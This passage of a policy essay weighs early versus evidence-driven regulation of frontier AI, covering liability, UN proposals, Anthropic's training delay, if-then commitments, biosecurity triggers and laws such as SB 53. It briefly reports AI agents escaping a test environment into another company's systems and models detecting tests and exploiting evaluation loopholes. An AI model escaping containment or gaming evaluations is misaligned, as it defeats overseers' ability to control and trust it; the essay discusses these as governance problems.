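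The result holds only after enough time has passed. By the same formula, the faster technology should be used in slightly more sectors than the slower one after 20 years (5% against 3%), because its extra output makes early adoption more attractive. After 40 years, it should be used in far fewer (30% against 78%). The result also requires that damage grows with the technology's capability and outweighs its benefits after a disaster. If some sectors would still be better off with the technology after a disaster, faster growth can favour faster adoption.

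Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-made disinformation while the public suffered the harm. A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct this, with higher rates where switching back is less likely. Since governments may not know enough to set a separate tax for every sector, Acemoglu and Lensman also considered a simpler rule, a "regulatory sandbox", which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free to use it. They proved that some rule of this kind would improve on doing nothing, provided that firms in every sector bear less than the full damage.

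The model gives weaker support for early action on biological and nuclear weapons. In the model, firms adopt AI openly, sector by sector, whereas a terrorist needs only one copy of a capable AI system. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans assumed instead that people learn about harms through use, and his advice was nearly the opposite. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the numbers are hugely uncertain and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Firms in most sectors already use AI, so adoption can no longer stay near 3% for two decades, but it is still possible to keep AI out of a few especially dangerous uses.

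### Why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough

Liability could make early rules unnecessary if companies expected to pay for all the harm they caused. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell found two considerations that usually favour liability: companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do, and courts have to act only when harm occurs. Two others favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm, or it may escape a lawsuit, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to it.

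Both of these problems are severe for an AI-assisted epidemic. As with tobacco, no payment can compensate the dead, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on a precaution that would prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

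Tracing the cause may also be difficult. An attacker might use several models, along with textbooks and advice from other people, and leave no record of which of them made the attack possible. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer might have no logs of its use.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make liability work for harms this large. He argued that courts should award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. These damages would reflect the catastrophic risk the company took, so it would pay for that risk before a catastrophe happened, while courts could still make it pay. Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance.

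The same invented company would face the full $5 billion of expected harm only if it expected to pay that much through near misses. If the dangerous release has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a near miss first, an award of $25 billion is enough, and the company can afford it. If the chance is only 1 in 50, the award would have to be $250 billion, five times what the company owns. Losing everything it owns would then amount to an expected payment of $1 billion, which is well short of $5 billion but 20 times the incentive under ordinary liability.

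Events in 2026 suggest that near misses happen when companies lose control of AI systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and into Hugging Face's systems, taking about 17,600 actions over five days by Hugging Face's count. This case has an identifiable victim and an identifiable developer, as Weil's scheme requires. A court would still have to estimate how likely the same weakness was to cause something far worse, and experts disagree widely about that.

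Biological attacks fit the liability scheme less well. If the police arrest a plotter before anyone falls ill, the plot is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but nobody has an injury to sue over. The same is true if testers find that a model gives dangerous instructions. The first injuries that anyone could sue over might come from an epidemic.

American law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. For an accident that did $10 million of damage, that suggests a limit of about $90 million, far below the $25 billion in the example. Courts may consider potential harm to the person suing, but most of the people an epidemic would have killed would not be plaintiffs. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a company that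 had been unlucky or careless might not have to pay them.

Damages awarded for near misses could make developers more careful about systems that tend to fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. They are a poor substitute for early rules when the first serious failure might be catastrophic.

### A legal duty, a ban and a licence

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction, even though the danger is not certain. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but say it is generally agreed to be above zero. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, which would apply to states even without a treaty on AI. They base the duty on this principle combined with the right to life, which human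 rights law already requires states to protect.

This argument would help advocates of early action because it would not depend on governments agreeing to anything new. However, Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Nearly every powerful technology would also meet a threshold of any probability above zero, so Sunstein's objection to the strong version of the principle applies. And a duty to regulate does not specify what the regulation should be, so a state that required companies to publish their safety plans could say that it had complied.

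The argument applies only partly to biological weapons, since an AI-assisted epidemic might kill millions of people without threatening human survival. The half of the argument based on the right to life still applies, because that right protects individuals whether or not humanity faces extinction.

The United Nations Security Council heard other proposals on 23 September 2026, at a meeting convened by France. It was the council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

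Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He chose the ban as an example of something all countries could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways for states to evaluate what frontier models can do and verify the results.

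A ban on its own might add little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, and a terrorist would ignore both treaties. But the convention has no inspection system, so the request for verification may be the more valuable part. If outside experts could confirm that a model does not help people make a pathogen, governments could enforce limits on the developer instead of relying on the attacker to obey.

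*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* argued that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. Bengio compared this requirement with the licences that governments require in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He also called for compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents.

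His proposal would move the burden of proof from the government, which now generally has to show that a model is dangerous to stop its release, to the developer, which would have to show that it is safe. This suits irreversible harm because the check comes before the harm can occur. In medicine, a drug company can run a clinical trial, and regulators broadly agree on what a good result looks like. AI lacks an equivalent, and Bengio said that AI companies offer no convincing technical solutions to the risks they admit. If nobody can yet demonstrate that a frontier model is safe, a strict licence would amount to a ban until somebody can. Bengio might accept that result, but a government should understand it before adopting such a licence.

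Altman took a position close to Bengio's, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the British and French foreign ministers also spoke in favour of international rules, while the United States rejected them. A day earlier, 20 countries had issued a joint statement calling for stronger oversight (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

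Companies rarely ask for limits on their own products. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but argued that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of AI agents. The companies also have a competitive reason to want rules that bind everyone, since a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals.

In July, 1,386 employees of these companies had made a similar point in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that society "may need the option to buy time" as AI begins to automate AI research. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate one. This is close to what Arrow and Fisher had in mind, since building the tools costs relatively little and leaves the decision to use them for later.

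### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic took a small early step on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment (how reliably they behave as intended) and the security of their weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

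A delay at one company may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities across the industry, because its rivals do not have to wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough.

A delay can do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights and improve its next model's behaviour, and six weeks might be enough to fix a security flaw that could have let thieves copy the weights. That would prevent an irreversible loss of control over that model, even if rivals reached the same capabilities on schedule. Whether the delay was worthwhile on those grounds depends on what Anthropic's engineers accomplish by January.

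Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment for research that would make future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the wait recurs with every new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had written in September that pacing might give "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not provide that much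 time.

Others who want early action think Anthropic should go much further. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He argued that the driver should stop, and that Amodei was offering to slow to 85.

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. They would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to continue, they would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

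## The case for early rules that gather evidence and tighten at agreed triggers

Pausing AI development would be an enormous commitment based on disputed evidence, and many people who accept the argument from irreversibility are unwilling to make it. They think the possibility of permanent harm is a reason to act now, but that uncertainty about its probability should limit how far governments go at first. They would start with rules that produce information and impose little burden, and add stricter ones if an agreed finding showed that the danger had grown.

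### The evidence dilemma

The choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for more is usually called the "evidence dilemma", a name from the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large international team published in January 2025. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may be unprepared, or a sudden leap in capabilities may make the risk impossible to reduce. Bommasani and colleagues quoted the report's passage on this dilemma in full when they explained their recommendations to California.

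Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. A bad rule can be hard to undo once companies have organised around it, so acting early and waiting both carry some risk of outcomes that are hard to reverse. That favours rules that legislators can easily revise.

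Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, the best models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A study that takes a year to design, run and publish may describe a model that few people still use.

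Rules that produce evidence can be worth having even if they work poorly. Take the invented technology from the argument about waiting, which brings benefits of 100 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,500. Adopting it at once was worth 50, and waiting one period for a perfect answer was worth 90. Now suppose that a testing and disclosure rule costs 5, causes no delay and never raises a false alarm. If the technology is dangerous, the rule reveals this before adoption with probability q, and officials then block it. The value of adopting under this rule is

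0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 1,300 − 5 = 45 + 130q

A rule that catches half of the dangerous cases is worth 110, which beats both alternatives. It beats immediate adoption if it catches more than about 4% of them, and it beats waiting if it catches more than about 35%. The benefit comes entirely from officials blocking the technology when the test finds a danger. If they publish the result and do nothing, the rule has no benefit and leaves them 5 worse off. This is why supporters of the middle position want to agree on the response in advance.

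### Evidence before the first disaster

Governor Newsom had asked for policy based on evidence, and some of SB 1047's critics took that to mean evidence of harm that had already occurred. Bommasani and colleagues interpreted evidence more broadly, to include theory, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies. They write that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to know that it would do extensive harm.

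The history of the atomic bomb mostly supports them. The Hiroshima bomb used a uranium design that nobody had tested in a full explosion, because its designers trusted the physics. They were less sure of their plutonium design and tested it in New Mexico in July 1945. Scientists at the site bet on the result, with guesses ranging from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was a little over 20,000. Theory had correctly predicted an enormous explosion but left much doubt about its size.

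No theory of AI-assisted attacks is nearly as firm as the physics that determines a bomb's yield, because an attack also depends on what people want, what they can obtain and how often they make mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the science of testing AI is immature, and argue that this is a reason to consult many kinds of evidence. This immaturity is also a reason to put less weight on any one simulation.

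Their best example of a successful forecast comes from the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Good models can therefore give decades of warning, though the people who own them may have reasons to keep quiet. Climate scientists could compare the forecasts with measured temperatures every year. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI-assisted epidemic that way, but researchers can check some of the steps leading to one, such as whether novices succeed at laboratory tasks with an AI model's help.

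Waiting for observed harm can mislead engineers even when they have plenty of data. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. That record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

### How early choices last

The California Report's second argument for moving early is that a technology's first design choices tend to persist. The internet's builders wrote its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976, researchers had documented 339 computer-related crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000, and were recommending stronger security.

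In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm to count the machines on the internet. Once it was spreading, he could not stop it. He became the first person convicted under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and received probation, a fine and community service, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that security failures now cost consumers between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP each year, a range so wide that it is hard to say how much earlier action would have saved.

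Better security in the 1970s would have had drawbacks, since computers were slow and encryption would have used much of their processing power. Engineers have since repaired some of the early weaknesses, for example by encrypting most web traffic. The history shows that late repairs are expensive and incomplete, not that they are impossible. It also shows that policymakers can fail to act on a warning. The worm was a visible failure that did limited damage, but they kept responding to individual incidents instead of reforming the underlying system.

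Seat belts, another example in the California Report, suggest that some policy windows stay open for a long time. A policy window is a limited period in which rules can still shape a technology without undue burden. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. The late rule still worked well, and the federal road safety agency credits belts with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. Bommasani and colleagues warn that AI is changing far too fast for a debate that long.

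The two cases differ in how easily people can replace the old design. A new car can have seat belts even if older cars don't, but a new computer has to communicate with machines already on the network. An AI model that people reach only through its developer's service is more like a car, because the developer can replace it with a safer version. An open-weight model can stay in use as long as anyone keeps a copy, so the window for rules on open weights is likely to close sooner.

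### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the claim that policy windows close. In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock once the system worked.

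Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

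Once several countries had bombs, nobody could place the technology under a single authority, and world stockpiles eventually exceeded 60,000 weapons. People who believe in policy windows can cite this as the result of missing one. But proposing controls early was not enough to get them adopted, and agreement may never have been possible. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the American plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the Americans still knew how to build one.

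Governments had other chances to control nuclear weapons after the failure of 1946. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The world lost the most ambitious form of control in 1946, but the weaker forms that followed still did a great deal of good. Missing an early chance to govern AI might have a similar result.

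Baruch and Gromyko also disagreed about who should move first. Agreed triggers are meant to solve this problem by having each side promise in advance what it will do when a specified event occurs. But both sides still need to trust whoever decides whether the event has occurred, and in 1946 the two governments could not agree on inspection either.

### Modest remedies for a grave warning

The California Report warns of irreversible harm, but its remedies are mild. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that companies disclose more, the law protect whistleblowers, outside experts evaluate models, and developers report harmful incidents to the government. None of these measures would by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

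Disclosure came first because outsiders knew so little about AI developers. A 2024 index gave major developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. The companies already had much of the missing information, so publishing it would cost fairly little.

Whistleblowers matter because some dangerous conduct is legal. For example, a company may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggested that protection could extend beyond reports of illegal acts. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who can be banned under many companies' terms of service for testing models' safety. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in a March 2024 letter.

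The incident-reporting proposal is modeled on aviation and medicine. Developers would have to report a narrow set of harms, users could report others voluntarily, and officials would widen the list as they learned more. This suits small, recurring harms but offers much less protection against an epidemic, because the first report might arrive after the outbreak had begun. Disclosure and outside testing can happen before release, so they protect better against irreversible harm.

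These measures have support well beyond California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from many countries asked policymakers for reporting that generates evidence. But Bommasani and colleagues left open which findings should lead the state to go beyond transparency.

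### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist then at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a way to fill that gap in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. In his main example, a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would require safeguards that prevent users from easily getting such help.

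People can agree on a rule that tightens at a set trigger without agreeing on when AI will reach that trigger. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away gives up almost nothing by accepting the rule, while someone who expects it next year gets a protection they believe will soon apply. Developers also learn in advance which safeguards they will need and can start building them.

Several companies include such promises in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A developer first describes how someone might cause a catastrophe, then identifies the capability that person would need from a model, designs tests for it, and specifies the protections required if the results are positive.

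As of February 2025, for example, Anthropic's framework required a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. When it was unclear whether Claude Opus 4 had reached this trigger, the company treated the model as if it had, which is a sensible rule when underestimating a model's abilities may lead to irreversible harm.

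A trigger also has to leave time to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months, a company tests for it every three months, and its protections take three months to build. A model under development might cross the alert level just after a test. The company would find out three months later and need another three to build the protections, by which time the ability would have doubled. The alert level must therefore be at most half the dangerous level. If the tests detect only half of the model's ability, the alert level must be at most a quarter of the dangerous level.

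Google has used an early alert of this kind. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said that the model had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks and that a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. Google defined that level as enough help with major attacks to cut their cost, or the resources they require, by about a factor of ten.

The main technical objection to triggers is that a model may cross one without anybody noticing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Users may also later find better ways to use a model. Wider margins, repeated tests and outside testers reduce this problem, and a company can add safeguards to a model it still hosts. These measures help little if the company discovers the capability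 after publishing the weights. A cautious framework would therefore set a lower trigger for publishing weights than for offering the same model as a service.

### Panjabi's triggers for AI and biology

Raj Panjabi has used a trigger in a real emergency. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately.

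Panjabi told him to wait. His team had agreed beforehand that the signal for alarm would be sustained person-to-person transmission. They worked with health officials to compare data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, and found no unexpected rise in cases. The agreed trigger kept them from overreacting, and Panjabi thinks it would also have kept them from dismissing a real emergency.

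Panjabi believes governments lack this discipline for AI. Bill Gates had warned that AI's ability to help with biological attacks crossed a threshold in 2026, but Panjabi observes that nothing followed because nobody had decided what to do when that happened. He proposes three triggers, each paired with an action.

| What Panjabi is watching for | The action he pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test AI models before release, instead of governments relying on voluntary disclosures |
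| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for AI systems that design biological material |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening at DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers |

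All three concern the step from a design on a screen to a pathogen in a laboratory, where Panjabi thinks physical barriers still hold. Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, including a researcher's questions about how H5N1 adapts to mammals, and had banned the accounts. Under Panjabi's list, it would matter whether the model helped anyone overcome a practical obstacle, and answering a dangerous question would not be enough.

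These triggers are less precise than the one he used in 2023. Doctors can count flu cases and compare them with previous years, but there is no standard measure of "substantially" less experience. Panjabi also doesn't specify who would decide that a trigger had been reached, which was his team's job in the White House.

Officials may also never see a trigger if they wait for it before adopting the matching action. They would probably need the tracing tools in Panjabi's second pair to discover that a suspicious sequence came from an AI system, and independent testing is one of the best ways to find out whether novices can solve expert problems. His proposals therefore make most sense if governments set up the testing and tracing now and save more burdensome measures, such as restricting access to a model, for when a trigger is reached. He does say that people should reduce these risks while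 they still can. When he wrote, a Senate bill on DNA screening had not moved since January.

### What companies must now do before any harm

Legislators have turned parts of this approach into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the California Report's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

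Each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, which matters because a model can be stolen or escape control before release.

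New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it offers companies a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

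| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Signed, not yet in force | Duties apply and the Commission can enforce the underlying act |
| Main duty before release | Publish a safety framework and a report on the new model | Much the same | Assess risks and send a framework and model report to the EU's AI Office |
| Who chooses the danger thresholds | The company | The company | The company, following the code's criteria |
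| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Only if the company's own framework contains one | Same | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | Same | Required, with exceptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
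| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The European code comes closest to a legal if-then commitment, since a company that signs it agrees not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. The two American laws require companies to publish and follow frameworks that they write themselves, so a developer with a vague framework might rarely have to change its plans.

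SB 53 gathers evidence, as the middle position requires, but it also lacks a built-in way to tighten. As FPF's *California's SB 53* explains, legislators dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general make rules, and instead asked the Department of Technology to send them recommendations. Stricter duties would generally need another bill, however alarming the evidence.

Illinois has since enacted a law that requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. Legislators in California and New York had both considered the same requirement and dropped it.

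Congress has passed neither a federal law on frontier models nor one that overrides state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would pre-empt state laws. According to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Congress seemed unable to agree on AI rules as of December. At the federal level, companies have mostly made voluntary promises, including those in the White House accord of October 2026.

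Events in Washington in 2026 show what can happen without an agreed trigger. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS recounts that the White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but in June created only a voluntary scheme. On 12 June the government also issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Officials acted quickly, but they improvised, and citizenship is a poor guide to whether a user is dangerous.

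### Companies as judges of their own models

Under most of these rules, the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, even though it loses money if it delays a release. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking developers' decisions about which risks to accept before release. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom himself saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

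Whistleblowers may be a weaker check than they appear. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects. The law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a problem might have to rely on the state's general employment law.

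Companies can also change their promises. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable, because delaying its own release would prevent little harm if a dangerous system was already available. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can in effect set the standard for all of them. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework, which makes weakening it more embarrassing but doesn't forbid it.

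Compulsory documentation improves on purely voluntary disclosure. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help a company's opponent in court. Such advice gives companies a reason to avoid writing dangers down, or perhaps to avoid looking for them. If the law requires every developer to record its risk assessments, no developer can protect itself by leaving them unwritten, and courts can compare one company's precautions with another's.

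Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

California legislators introduced several stricter bills on 7 December 2026. One would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Another, SB 27, would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research and delay their use of new models in that research. In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz, a commentator who reads AI bills closely, endorsed SB 27 but wrote that he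 would not have supported such a bill a year earlier. He now thinks the situation is urgent enough to accept the risk of a badly designed law. His change of mind is the kind of tightening that the middle position allows for, but nobody had agreed in advance what would justify it.

### When asking for evidence becomes a way to delay

People who oppose a rule can always ask for more research first. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with three quotations that call for better evidence before action and are hard to tell apart. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate policy, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

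They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article whose 17 authors included Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li. By their count, five of the 17, including Li, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A note added later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but gave no details. Readers should know about such interests, but the evidence is sometimes thin, and neither the interests nor the resemblance to tobacco-era language shows that the argument is wrong.

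More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule on nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

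They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, reporting risk assessments, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. By February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government AI institute, while the European Union had adopted nine. California has since adopted several more through SB 53, including published risk plans and incident reporting.

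Some developers may object that 15 duties are too many. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules usually cost much less than bans, and that leading companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding duties. This reply is less convincing for small developers, which is one reason SB 53 places its main duties on large ones. Others fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that people in a democracy should not be kept from learning about the products they use.

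A sincere request for evidence is fairly easy to recognise, because the person making it will support a way of collecting the evidence and say what result would change their mind. Newsom did the first when he vetoed SB 1047, commissioned a study and signed SB 53 a year later, but he did not say which finding would make him accept a shutdown requirement. Tobacco companies could keep asking for one more study partly because, when the first strong results appeared in the 1950s, nobody had settled how much proof would be enough.

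## The case for waiting for evidence and building resilience

Some people who would wait for evidence oppose any new duties on AI companies, because they expect such duties to slow useful work and think the companies can police themselves. Others want a good deal of regulation but would aim most of it at the DNA suppliers, laboratories and computer networks that an attacker has to get past. The Trump administration mostly opposes new rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for different rules. They support many of the California Report's disclosure measures but reject most limits on what developers may release.

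### Precaution has victims too

Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle still applies when the feared harm is permanent, because the deaths a precaution causes are as irreversible as those it prevents. A rule can cause deaths by delaying something useful, such as a medicine. It can also expose people to a different danger, which Sunstein called a substitute risk. When American officials considered a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water, they worried that the cost would drive people from local water systems to private wells with high levels of contamination.

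Germany is a larger example. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government decided to close all its nuclear plants by 2022, and power companies burned more coal and gas to replace the lost nuclear power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

A rule on AI could have similar effects. If developers had to block most questions about viruses, some attackers would switch to an open-weight model without safeguards, while vaccine researchers who obeyed the rule would work more slowly.

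Sunstein thought people miss these costs because they attend to one danger at a time. They feel a loss more keenly than a forgone gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took excessive precautions, and some drove further to avoid the risk, which probably put them in more danger. A vivid story about an engineered plague may have the same effect on legislators, who will never meet the patients who die because a cure was delayed.

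He also considered that defenders of precaution might reply that officials tend to neglect risks that will not show up for years, and that a precautionary rule can correct for this. He accepted that this sometimes works and that unlikely catastrophes deserve careful attention, but he objected to looking at only one side.

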